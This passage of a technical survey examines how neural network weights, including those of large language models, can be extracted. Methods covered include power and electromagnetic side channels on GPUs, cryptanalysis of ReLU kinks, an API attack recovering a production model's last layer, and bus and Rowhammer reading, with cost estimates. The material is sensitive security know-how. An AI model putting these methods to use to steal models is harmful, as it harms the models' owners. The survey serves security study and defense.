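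Exact weights would matter for a few narrower aims. A checksum, a short code used to verify a file, changes completely if one bit is wrong, so an approximate copy can't show that a device contains a particular file. An attacker might also want to know how a company changed a public model for its own use, but if the changes are small, errors of the same size would hide them. Both aims require recovering digits that hardly affect what the network does, which rounding tends to remove from the signal.

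The difficulty of exact recovery gives a model's owner little protection, because the rounding that stops an attacker from finding the last digits of each weight also makes those digits unimportant. The protection comes from noise and network depth, which make even approximate recovery difficult.

### Integer weights

Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem within a sum. In the 8-bit network that Horvath and colleagues attacked, the GPU adds the products in a 32-bit integer register. Even 2,048 products of the largest possible size add up to only about 34 million, far below the register's limit of about 2.1 billion, so the chip never has to round. Changing a weight therefore changes the sum whenever its input is not zero.

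Reversed signs should also be easier to detect. Processors usually store a negative integer by inverting the bits of the positive one and adding 1, so 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101. This changes the Hamming weight from 2 to 7. The size of the change varies from number to number, so correlation would not ignore it as it would a constant offset. Doubling a weight, however, as in the earlier example with 3 and 6, is a worse problem for integers than for floating-point numbers.

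*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes networks with short integer weights as especially vulnerable, because each weight has so few possible values. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recovered a complete 8-bit first layer, which is also encouraging for an attacker, but they had to choose the inputs to keep the number of candidates small.

Jap and colleagues simulated an attack on a whole 8-bit network, GoogleNet, which has about 6.8 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used 100,000 slightly noisy traces for each weight. Some bits contributed more to the simulated signal than others, and they compared attackers who knew these differences with attackers who assumed all bits contributed equally. They first measured the success rate on 250 random weights and 250 random biases.

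| Simulated chip and attacker | Weights exact | Biases exact | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits nearly equal, attacker assumes equal | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Bits very unequal, attacker assumes equal | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Bits very unequal, attacker knows the differences | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

The original had an accuracy of 62.36%, so a copy with fewer than half of its weights exactly right lost only three percentage points. This agrees with the finding for floating-point networks that exact weights are not essential.

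The failed recovery in the second row left the copy no more accurate than random guessing. Jap and colleagues attribute this to the wrong leakage model, but most of the damage appears to have come from the biases. The weights in that row were off by only about 1 on average, less than in either of the other rows, while the biases were off by about 26,000. An attacker may therefore be able to tolerate many wrong weights but not badly wrong biases. This matters for BarraCUDA, which recovered 8-bit weights but left out the accompanying 32-bit biases.

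The simulation is optimistic in other ways. Its noise was far below BarraCUDA's level, and the paper doesn't describe how errors in one layer affected the recovery of the next. Qaiss and colleagues think that integer networks may be easier to attack than floating-point ones, but they left this for future work. Integer arithmetic would remove the collisions caused by addition, but it wouldn't restore the variety that inputs lose in deeper layers. Storing those inputs as 8-bit integers could reduce that variety further, because each can take at most 256 values and small ones round to zero.

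## What changes when the target is a large language model?

The attacks described so far targeted image classifiers, except for one experiment in *Kraken*. In that experiment, Horvath and colleagues measured a GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about 1.24 billion weights. A language model computes the same kind of weighted sums as an image classifier, so CPA applies to it in principle. But the attacker has far less control over the numbers that enter those sums, and the GPU that *Kraken* targeted adds up eight products before it stores a result.

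### How a language model uses its weights

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It first looks up each input token in an embedding table, which holds a list of 2,048 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the model computes with these lists, called embeddings, rather than the text.

The embeddings pass through 16 transformer blocks. Each block first multiplies every token's list by three weight matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to the token's list, so information can pass from one token to another. The rest of the block consists mainly of dense layers that process each token separately. After the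 last block, a final matrix turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

These steps are visible in a chip's signal. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The trace for one token showed the lookup, 16 similar stretches for the blocks, and the final matrix. They wanted to recover the user's text, not the weights.

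Every number in a query, key or value is a sum of 2,048 products, so to an attacker, each of the three matrices that produce them is a dense layer. Horvath and colleagues call these matrices the attacker's main interest, but they contain only about 8% of this model's weights. About 65% are in the later dense layers of each block, and 21% are in the embedding table.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the inputs

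To attack 8-bit weights on a GPU, BarraCUDA and Kraken set most of the inputs to zero, which left one unknown weight in each sum. This doesn't work on a language model, because the attacker can choose the tokens but not the numbers in their embeddings. To isolate the eighth weight in a group of eight, the attacker would need tokens whose embeddings have zeros in the first seven places and different values in the eighth. Training sets these numbers, and nothing in it produces such a pattern.

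Keeping the seven numbers constant would also help the attacker, but changing the token changes all eight at once. Suppose each number takes about 1,000 values across the vocabulary, independently of the others. The probability that two tokens agree on those seven numbers would then be 10^−21. The vocabulary has only about 8 billion pairs of tokens, so the attacker could not expect to find even one suitable pair.

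Ordinary text still gives an attacker the varied inputs to the first block that CPA requires, because the embeddings vary from token to token.

The attacker also has to know the embeddings. Horvath and colleagues assume that the target is an adapted version of an open model, so anyone can download the original embedding table. In a company's own model the table is secret, and in a model of this size it holds about 263 million weights. Looking up a token only copies numbers from memory, so there is no partial sum to attack. Without the table, the attacker can't calculate the inputs to the first block, so the layer-by-layer method can't start. Llama 3.2 1B also uses the table as its final matrix, and the chip does multiply by it there, but the attacker would have to recover all 16 blocks to know the inputs to that step. Image networks don't have this problem because the pixel values go straight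 into the first layer.

### Searching for one weight among eight

The GPU in Kraken's experiment, an RTX 4090, ran the model on its Tensor Cores. Each stored result adds eight products:

s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₈·x₈

The weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits but a wider range than the one described earlier. Guessing all eight at once would mean searching 8 × 16 = 128 bits, which is impossible. Horvath and colleagues therefore split the sum into the product they want and a remainder r:

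s = w₈·x₈ + r

If r is the same in every trace while x₈ varies, the attacker only has to guess w₈ and one unknown number. The paper gives 5,106 plausible values for a weight in the first layer, or 12.3 bits. The remainder is a 32-bit number, so it has at most 2^32 possible values. Together this gives

5,106 × 2^32 ≈ 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 2^44.3

or about 22 trillion combinations, which the paper rounds to 44 bits per weight. The paper also says that the weights are between 10^−10 and 1 in size. That range actually contains 8,520 bfloat16 values, counting both signs, while 5,106 corresponds to a lower limit of 10^−6. Using the larger number would add less than one bit to the search.

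The bigger problem is that r does not stay constant when the inputs are real embeddings, so nobody can yet use ordinary text to carry out the attack that requires the 44-bit search. Horvath and colleagues suggest forcing r to a constant value by interfering with the chip, for example with a laser, but they doubt that this is practical. Otherwise, the attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Core, before it adds the products together, which would bring the search back down to 5,106 candidates. However, they don't know exactly how the Tensor Core computes its intermediate sums, and they left attacks on those sums for future work.

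### How the search compares with training

To estimate the total for a whole model, assume that the 44-bit search works for every weight and needs 4,000 averaged traces, the number in Kraken's experiment. The attack would then take

2.2 × 10^13 combinations × 1.24 × 10^9 weights × 4,000 traces ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 steps

or about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, since each step is a multiplication and an addition. Meta reported training the model on up to 9 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that took about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. The attack would need about 3,200 times as much arithmetic as training. The training figure leaves out the larger Llama models whose outputs Meta also used, but including them would not come close to closing the gap.

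Using fewer traces can't solve this. With 22 trillion combinations for every weight, even two traces would make the search take more arithmetic than the training did. Only a smaller search would make the attack feasible, as the table shows with the arithmetic for recovering all 1.24 billion weights, again using 4,000 averaged traces. Where the attacker guesses eight weights together, one search covers all eight.

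| What the attacker guesses | Combinations | Arithmetic compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, with the other seven known | 5,106 | Less than a millionth |
| Eight 4-bit weights together | 4.3 billion | 8% |
| One weight and a constant 32-bit remainder | 22 trillion | 3,200 times |
| Eight bfloat16 weights together | 5 × 10^29 | 10^19 times |

The 44 bits are an upper bound on the number of guesses for an attacker who can keep the remainder constant, but not on the total work, because a noisy chip or a deep layer could require many more than 4,000 averaged traces.

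An attacker with that much control could use less computation than Horvath and colleagues estimate, because they assume a full search for every weight. After finding w₈ and r, the attacker could vary x₇ and hold the other inputs at their old values. The only unknown would then be w₇, because r already includes the old product w₇·x₇. The attacker would therefore need the 44-bit search only once for each group of eight weights, which would reduce the total to about 400 times the computation used for training.

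Searching in stages could help even more. If it achieved the same 34,000-fold reduction for the remainder that Fillo and colleagues achieved on a microcontroller, the total would fall to about 1% of the training arithmetic. The reduction would probably be far smaller on a GPU, because its signal is much weaker.

Lower-precision weights might help an attacker who can't control the inputs at all. Horvath and colleagues note that models typically run with weights of 4 to 16 bits. Eight 4-bit weights have only 2^32 combinations, so the attacker could guess all eight together, with ordinary text as the input. This assumes that the GPU converts the weights to 16 bits before multiplying, as it does in some programs, and still adds eight products at a time.

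The attacker would also need to know the scale of the weights. Programs usually convert weights to 4 bits in blocks, scaling each block so that its largest weight fills the available range. As Horvath and colleagues point out, the attacker therefore knows before measuring anything that one weight in the block has an extreme value. The scale is still unknown, and guessing a 16-bit scale along with the first eight weights would mean guessing 48 bits. Nobody appears to have tested any of these shortcuts on a language model.

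### A weight signal from one metre away

Kraken's experiment on Llama also tested whether an attacker has to touch the hardware. Near-field attacks put a probe almost on the chip, which on a large consumer GPU requires removing the heat sink and risks overheating. Horvath and colleagues instead placed an antenna up to 100 cm away, with a sheet of glass in between at the longest distance. The chip's clock acts like a weak radio transmitter, and they treated its signal as a carrier wave whose strength varies slightly with the data.

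As in BarraCUDA, the first test compared traces in which one weight was fixed with traces in which it changed at random. With 300,000 traces, the difference was visible for a single weight in the first layer.

They then tried to recover the eighth weight in each of the three matrices from 100 cm away, through the glass. They averaged 2 million traces down to 4,000, one for each input, and gave the attack the true values of the first seven weights. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value had key rank 0 in the query matrix, 4 in the key matrix and 11 in the value matrix.

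These ranks are good evidence that the signal carries information about the weights. By chance, the true value would be among the first twelve candidates only about once in 425 attempts. But the paper presents the three weights as examples, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed on other weights. An attacker who didn't know the answers would also have picked the wrong value in two of the three cases.

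Knowing the first seven weights removes the hardest part of the problem, because the attacker can then calculate the remainder for every input, even though it changes. The experiment doesn't show how a real attacker, who would have to find those seven weights first, could do so. It also covered only single weights in the first layer, while the model has more than a billion weights.

Horvath and colleagues judge the result similarly. They call it a proof of concept that shows leakage exists at a distance, and write that exploiting it is not yet practical. They expect more traces to help. At 25 cm without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm.

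A model's architecture is much easier to read from a distance than its weights. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that an attack called ModelSpy recovered layer configurations from GPU emissions at up to six metres. A change of layer alters the whole chip's activity for many clock cycles, whereas changing one weight briefly alters a few bits. ModelSpy's range is therefore weak evidence of how far away weights can be read.

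### Would depth be as much of an obstacle?

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that current techniques are unlikely to scale to models like GPT-3, which has 96 transformer layers, or Google's PaLM, which has 118. These counts understate the depth, because each GPT-3 layer contains four successive steps with weights, for a total of 384.

This conclusion is inferred from image classifiers, and a language model would probably be easier to recover per layer. The classifiers in those experiments reduce every picture to one of ten labels, whereas a language model has to choose among more than 100,000 tokens, so it has to preserve more differences between its inputs. Each block also adds its results to its input instead of replacing it, which helps carry the original variation forward. Llama's dense layers use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so they rarely produce the exact zeros that made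 some weights in image networks impossible to recover.

The work by Alhalawani and colleagues gives some indirect support. They used traces from the final matrix to reconstruct the list of 2,048 numbers that enters it, then predicted the token from that list. For words in their training data, the prediction was correct 94.3% of the time. For other words, the correct token ranked in the top 100 of 128,256 possible tokens in 67% of cases. The numbers at the end of the model must therefore differ considerably from one token to another, but this doesn't prove that each number varies enough for CPA, which works on one input at a time.

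A long prompt could also help the attacker, because the model processes all its tokens together. With a 1,000-token prompt, the model uses each weight 1,000 times in a single run. Kraken's method of combining several uses of the same weight could in principle exploit this, although many of the signals would overlap. The model generates its answer one token at a time, using each weight only once at each step.

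A noise-free simulation like the one by Qaiss and colleagues could settle much of this for a small transformer, without any measurements. Nobody seems to have published such a result.

### Parallel hardware

Collecting more traces reduces the effect of ordinary noise, but not of some interference from parallel hardware. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied units that multiply the same input by different weights at the same time, as happens in a dense layer. Because the units share an input, the other units' signals are related to the one the attacker is looking for, so they don't average out.

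In a simulation without noise, the correct weight no longer had the highest correlation once about 15 units ran in parallel. On a real FPGA, the attack recovered no correct weights with eight or more units, even from 100,000 traces. It still failed at eight units when the researchers supplied the true values of all earlier weights. They measured the power use of the whole chip, and they conclude that attacking more units requires a local measurement that picks up only a few of them.

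The FPGA experiment's limit of eight simultaneous multiplications can't apply to GPUs in general, because Kraken ranked the correct value of one weight first from a metre away, on a GPU that does thousands at once. The two experiments differ in number format, hardware and leakage model, and Kraken added up the predictions for many results that use the same weight with different inputs. But the FPGA experiment shows that an attack can fail for a reason that more traces won't fix, and this may affect many of the weights that Kraken did not test.

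### Sharing the chip with other users

Companies that serve language models usually process several requests together in a batch, so that the GPU can use each weight it loads for all of them. Horvath and colleagues tested batches of 32 and 128 and still found a signal that depended on a single weight, though it was slightly weaker for the larger batch. However, every request in the batch was a copy of the same input, which is the best case for an attacker. On a real server, the attacker doesn't know what the other users' requests contain.

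As a simple case, suppose that the B requests in a batch contribute equally and independently to the signal at a given moment. An attacker who knows all of them can add up the predictions for all B, while one who knows only a single request has to treat the others as noise and needs B times as many traces. For a batch of 32, Kraken's 2 million traces would become 64 million.

The loss compared with running the same request alone could be much smaller, because most of the noise may come from elsewhere. BarraCUDA, for example, still worked with 16 images in a batch. Timing may be a more serious problem. A busy server constantly adds and removes requests, so the attacker's tokens would end up in a different place in the calculation from one run to the next, and the traces would be hard to align. No one has published a measurement of either effect on a language model.

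### Models spread over several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. At two bytes per weight, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes and must be split across at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs. Nobody seems to have published measurements of weight leakage from a model split this way, so we can only infer how the split affects leakage.

If a model is split so that each GPU holds different layers, the attacker has to measure every GPU. Each layer is still calculated the same way, so finding a weight is no harder. If the GPUs instead share each layer, each one may add up only part of each sum. This could help the attacker slightly, because the sums are shorter and a mistake in recovering one GPU's weights doesn't affect the partial sums on another. From a distance, though, an antenna would pick up signals from several identical chips doing similar work at once. A large provider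 also runs many copies of a model, so the attacker would have to make sure that all their requests reach the copy they are measuring.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each block replaces one large dense layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that sends each token to a few of them. *MoEcho* (2025) explains how the choice of experts depends on the user's text, so someone who can observe which experts are active can learn about the text.

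*GATEBLEED* (2025) measured such a leak on an Intel processor with a built-in unit for multiplying matrices. In a test model with two experts, the attack identified the active one every time when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. It was less reliable when the experts were more similar. Both attacks reveal which weights the model uses, but not their values.

The main effect on weight extraction is probably that each expert processes fewer tokens. If the gating network sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and uses them equally often, each expert receives about one token in 32. The attacker then needs about 32 times as many tokens to collect the same amount of data on an expert's weights, unless they can find texts that activate that expert more often.

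Errors could also have larger consequences in a mixture of experts. In an ordinary layer, rounding often removes the effect of a small mistake. In a mixture of experts, the same mistake could change a close routing decision and send a token to the wrong expert in the attacker's copy, which would make the prediction for that token useless. An attacker who could observe the real choice of expert, as in *GATEBLEED*, could detect and exclude these cases. These effects on weight extraction follow from how the models work, but no one appears to have measured them.

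### Evidence from data-centre chips

The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, and the Jetson boards in the other GPU attacks are small edge devices. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have recovered weights from the accelerators that run large models in data centres. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies such attacks at Binghamton University, wrote in the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of language models. He considers complete recovery too ambitious even for smaller vision models.

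Some recent work measures data-centre chips, but for other purposes. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used an A100, a data-centre GPU that several customers can share. An unprivileged program running under a different user account could read the whole GPU's power use every 20 milliseconds. In a separate test, a program inside a container with only a small slice of the GPU could read it too. An attacker in the cloud may therefore be able to measure power without physical access.

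However, the measurement is far too coarse for CPA. An A100 runs at up to about 1.4 billion clock cycles per second, so 20 milliseconds cover about 28 million cycles. A single reading combines the effects of a huge number of weights, whereas the attacks on edge GPUs required finding the moment when one partial sum replaced another.

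## Can other methods recover the remaining weights more cheaply?

CPA takes a lot of work because it compares thousands of candidates for each weight against a noisy signal. Some other attacks instead use the model's outputs to solve equations for the weights. Others read the bits of the weights as a computer moves or stores them. Both approaches can take far less work per weight, but each applies only to certain models or requires certain kinds of access.

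| What the attacker observes | What experiments have recovered | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of a ReLU network | Up to about 0.9 million weights, mostly in the first layer | Queries, which rise steeply with depth |
| Which neurons are active, read from a chip's signal | Up to 1.7 million weights, assuming error-free readings | Queries, times the recordings needed for each |
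| Output scores of a language model | The last layer, up to symmetries | Size of that layer |
| Data on a bus or in memory | Whole models, if the data are unencrypted | Number of bits read |

### How kinks expose the weights

When an attacker moves the input of a ReLU network along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron's total crosses zero. ReLU then switches that neuron on or off, and the slope of the output changes abruptly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these changes in slope to recover weights. They call an input at which a neuron's total is zero a critical point.

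Suppose a neuron computes 3·x₁ − 6·x₂ + 3, and the next layer multiplies its output by 2. With x₂ held at 0, the kink appears at x₁ = −1. At that point, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 12 in the direction of x₂, so the second weight is twice as large as the first in magnitude. When both inputs increase together, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 18 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The position of the kink then gives the bias.

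The attacker now knows that the weights and bias are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, but not their size. The size doesn't matter, because a neuron with weights and bias a third as large has the same effect if the next layer multiplies its output by 6 instead of 2. The attacker still needs the overall sign, which is one extra bit for each neuron, because −1, 2 and −1 would put the kink in the same place but switch the neuron on at the wrong side of it. Once they have the signs, they can calculate the layer's outputs and attack the next layer.

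Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. A much smaller network with three hidden layers took about 200 queries per parameter.

### Finding the signs

The 2020 attack generally found the signs by trying every combination in a layer. This is feasible for ten neurons, which have 1,024 combinations, but not for 256, which have about 10^77.

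Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a test of one neuron at a time. Starting from a critical point, they change the input slightly in the direction that affects the chosen neuron most, then in the opposite direction. ReLU blocks the change on one side and lets it through on the other, so the side with the larger change in output is usually the active one. Other neurons can mask the effect, so they repeat the test at about 200 points and take a majority vote. Using separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, they found all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

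That experiment recovered only the signs. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) timed the whole attack in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that recovering the weight ratios now took nearly all of the time. They took 98 minutes to extract a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on handwritten digits.

Deeper networks were much harder to attack. In one with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, recovering the second layer took about eight minutes. After 36 hours, the attack had found only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth, although each of these layers has only 272 parameters. An inactive neuron outputs zero, which hides the weight that multiplies that output, much as zero inputs hide weights from CPA. For each earlier neuron, the attacker therefore needs at least one critical point at which it is active.

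Some of this difficulty came from a flaw in the method. The attacker has to combine partial results from several critical points, and the original check sometimes combined results from different layers. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) report in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that an improved method published in 2025 recovered 95% of the weights in each layer of a network with eight hidden layers.

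Mistakes also do more damage than in the CPA simulations, where many small errors faded. Foerster and colleagues found that a single wrong sign in a layer made recovery of the next layer fail. They propose trying every combination of the uncertain signs in parallel and discarding those that lead to errors. In their tests, no more than ten neurons were uncertain or wrong, so this would take at most 1,024 parallel attempts.

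### What polynomial time promises

An attack takes polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Doubling a layer's width might then multiply the work by eight or sixteen, whereas it would square the number of combinations an exhaustive search for the signs has to try.

Foerster and colleagues give the work of finding the signs in one layer as proportional to

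s · m · d³

where s is the number of tests per neuron, m is the number of neurons in the layer, and d is the larger of m and the number of inputs to the network. The network in the 32-minute experiment had 3,072 inputs and 256 neurons per layer. If the formula held exactly, a ReLU network with 12,288 inputs and as many neurons in each layer would take about 3,000 times as long, or nearly nine days per layer on the same computer. This is slow but possible, while trying 2^12,288 combinations is not.

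But a polynomial-time attack isn't necessarily practical, and the proof assumes infinitely precise arithmetic. The attacks have targeted networks that compute with 64-bit numbers. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, a useful change to the input typically changed the output by around a billionth. Adjacent 16-bit numbers near 1 are about a thousandth apart, so a network that computes in 16 bits would round such a change away. The attacker could make larger changes to the input, but these are more likely to cross the kinks of other neurons and confuse the result. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that these attacks don't apply to the 16-bit image networks they studied.

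The parameter counts also make the attacks look more general than they are. In the network with 100,480 parameters, nearly all the weights are in the first layer, where the attacker controls every input. Recovering weights in later layers takes more queries, and modern networks have most of their weights in those layers.

### When the attacker sees only the answer

Many services return only a label, such as "dog", instead of exact scores. The attacker then can't measure slopes but can find the decision boundary, where the label changes.

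*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that the shape of this boundary is enough to find the kinks. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, where it usually bends. The attacker follows the boundary from one bend to the next, collecting critical points without seeing a score. This attack worked on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, while the previous labels-only attack had worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

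About 84% of those parameters are in the first layer. Coqueret and colleagues point out that the attack left out the last layer and that its results for each layer depend on the assumption that all earlier layers were recovered perfectly. The result is therefore closer to separate successful attacks on each hidden layer than to the theft of a working network.

Ito, Miura and Todo also dispute the claim of polynomial time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They show that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, because hardly any input reaches the neuron's kink and the chance of observing it falls exponentially with depth. Carlini and colleagues had set such cases aside as unlikely in normally trained networks.

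Max pooling causes another problem. If a neuron switches on or off but its output isn't the largest in its group, pooling discards that output and the boundary doesn't bend. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without modification because a convolution is a special case of a dense layer, but the pooling that often follows a convolution is not.

Research on these limits is moving quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes labels-only experiments on a small image network, LeNet-5 with max pooling. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. Asselineau and colleagues presented a paper at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 on extracting networks with "non-linear activations",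 which suggests that the restriction to ReLU may be loosening too. The networks in these experiments are still much smaller than a large language model.

### Using a side channel to divide the problem

Coqueret and colleagues combined both kinds of attack. They used a chip's electromagnetic signal to find out whether a neuron is active, then calculated its weights from critical points. This lets the attacker attack each layer separately, instead of inferring what happens inside the network from its final output.

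A neuron's state produces a much stronger signal than a weight does. The software on their microcontroller used the constant-time ReLU that Maji and colleagues had recommended as a defense against timing attacks. This ReLU copies the total's sign bit into all 32 bits of a mask, then uses the mask to keep the total or replace it with zero. Positive and negative totals therefore produce masks that differ in all 32 bits, while two candidate weights may give partial sums that differ in only one. A clustering program can sort the traces into two groups, so the attacker doesn't need a second board or known weights, and doesn't need to know at first which group is the active one.

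To find a critical point, the attacker takes two inputs for which the neuron is in different states and tests the input halfway between them. They keep the half in which the state changes and repeat the process, until the two inputs are almost identical. This takes about 40 comparisons. Each critical point gives one equation:

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b = 0

With n different critical points, the attacker can solve for the n weights and the bias b, up to a common factor. In practice they collect at least one more and look for the best fit. They also compare the states of different neurons, which reduces all the unknown signs in a layer to a single choice. The wrong choice gives a poor fit in the next layer.

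Solving the equations for a neuron with 3,072 inputs takes about 20 billion operations, or 6 million per weight, whereas BarraCUDA's program needed 23 trillion steps for each weight. There is no longer a need to search for candidates, so most of the work is measurement.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Answers that match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short version of MobileNet, with convolutions and pooling | 5,234 | 0.4 million | 88.4% |
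| Dense network from the labels-only attack | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Larger dense network | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |

Most of the mismatches came from the last layer. It has no ReLU, so the researchers trained a replacement on the labels instead of solving for its weights. When they gave the MobileNet copy the original last layer, 99.56% of its answers matched the original model's.

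These results assume every reading of a neuron's state is correct. In a test with 12 neurons on the real chip, a single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time, and the researchers had made the chip signal when each ReLU ran. At that rate, the chance of getting 40 comparisons right in a row would be 0.2%. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each comparison to 99.9%, which makes 96.1% of the critical points correct.

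That is still too low for the basic method to work on a large first layer, since each neuron with 3,072 inputs needs more than 3,000 correct critical points. If the errors are independent, voting over about 31 traces would give a fully correct set for nine in ten neurons. The 77 million queries for the network with 935,370 parameters would then require about 2.4 billion recordings, which would take more than three years at BarraCUDA's rate of 2 million a day on a GPU. A method that tolerates some wrong critical points would need fewer recordings. Coqueret and colleagues suggest one but haven't tested it.

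So the hybrid attack needs less computation than CPA but probably not fewer measurements, at least on a microcontroller. CPA can reuse the same traces for every weight, whereas the search for a critical point needs new inputs for each neuron. But the hybrid attack needs no second device and no list of candidates, which is useful for 32-bit weights.

Depth also remains a problem. In the short MobileNet, which used 32-bit numbers, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. A 16-bit network stores each weight with 13 fewer binary digits of precision, so if errors grew at the same rate, they would be as large as typical weights after about four layers. Coqueret and colleagues also found that some neurons have an input that is almost always zero, and these neurons could need up to ten times as many queries. The same lack of variety in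 inputs makes deep layers hard for CPA.

### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model is unusually exposed because only a simple conversion to probabilities follows it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to recover weights from commercial models through an API, the interface customers' programs use to send prompts and receive answers.

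The output layer multiplies a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is a few thousand, so the scores can't vary independently.

In a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and three tokens, the scores might be

a·(1, 0, 2) + b·(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, 2a + b)

where a and b depend on the prompt. The third score is always twice the first plus the second. Although each answer contains three numbers, all the answers lie on a plane, and two different answers are enough to determine which plane it is. In a real model, the answers lie in a space with h dimensions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and checks how many independent directions the scores have. For an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the number stopped rising at 2,048, however many more prompts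 the researchers sent.

The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also gives the attacker W·G, where W is the weight matrix and G is an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. In the toy model, the attacker would know the plane but not which two directions in it are the columns of W. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can find W exactly from the scores of an ordinary transformer, because other weights would give the same scores.

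No known commercial API returned all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. With a large enough bias, an attacker can push any four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, then subtract the bias to find their scores relative to the reference. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary recovers the full set of relative scores for one prompt. At four scores per query, the attacker needs about one query for every four weights in the matrix, so the cost grows in proportion to the size of the layer.

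Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars, and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under 200 dollars, and estimated that recovering its full last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. Ada and babbage have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so their last layers together hold about 150 million weights. Recovering them was over a million times cheaper per weight than BarraCUDA's analysis.

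The method stops there because it needs the last step to be a plain matrix multiplication from a small space into a larger one. Earlier layers include attention, normalisation and activation functions, which are not linear, and the attacker sees their results only after later layers have changed them. Attacks that use kinks don't help either. Carlini and colleagues note that language models take tokens instead of adjustable numbers, mostly use activation functions other than ReLU, return answers with limited precision, and are far larger than the networks those attacks targeted.

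The recovered layer would help CPA little, even for a model such as Llama 3.2 1B, which uses the same matrix as its embedding table. CPA requires the exact embeddings, but each number in the recovered W·G can mix thousands of true values. For a hidden width of 2,048, G contains about 4 million unknown numbers.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone may not be enough, since the paper also describes a version of the attack for APIs that accept biases but don't return probabilities. A company can't make a similar change to the signal given off by a chip it has already sold.

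### Reading weights on a bus or in memory

A computer has to copy a model's weights to its processor before it can use them. If the attacker can read this data in transit, they don't need to infer the weights. A fast connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer can carry the 350 gigabytes of a model with 175 billion weights in well under a minute, whereas CPA at BarraCUDA's speed would take 2 million GPU-years to recover them. The time needed to read the weights grows with the amount of data, regardless of how many possible values each weight has.

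Yuankun Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hermes attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2021. They recorded the unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection through which a computer sends commands and data to its GPU, and reconstructed whole models that were as accurate as the originals. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and has to work out how the GPU's software packs its data. The connection carries the weights themselves rather than a by-product of computing with them, so Hermes isn't a side-channel attack in the strict sense. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the lack of a full-model extraction through power or electromagnetic signals.

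DeepSteal, which Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues presented in 2022, reads memory indirectly through Rowhammer, an effect in which rapidly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits next to it, so a program can learn something about another program's memory by watching for flips in its own. This fits a broad definition of a side channel, although Coqueret and colleagues class the attack as fault injection. DeepSteal needs software on the same machine and memory vulnerable to Rowhammer, but no probe.

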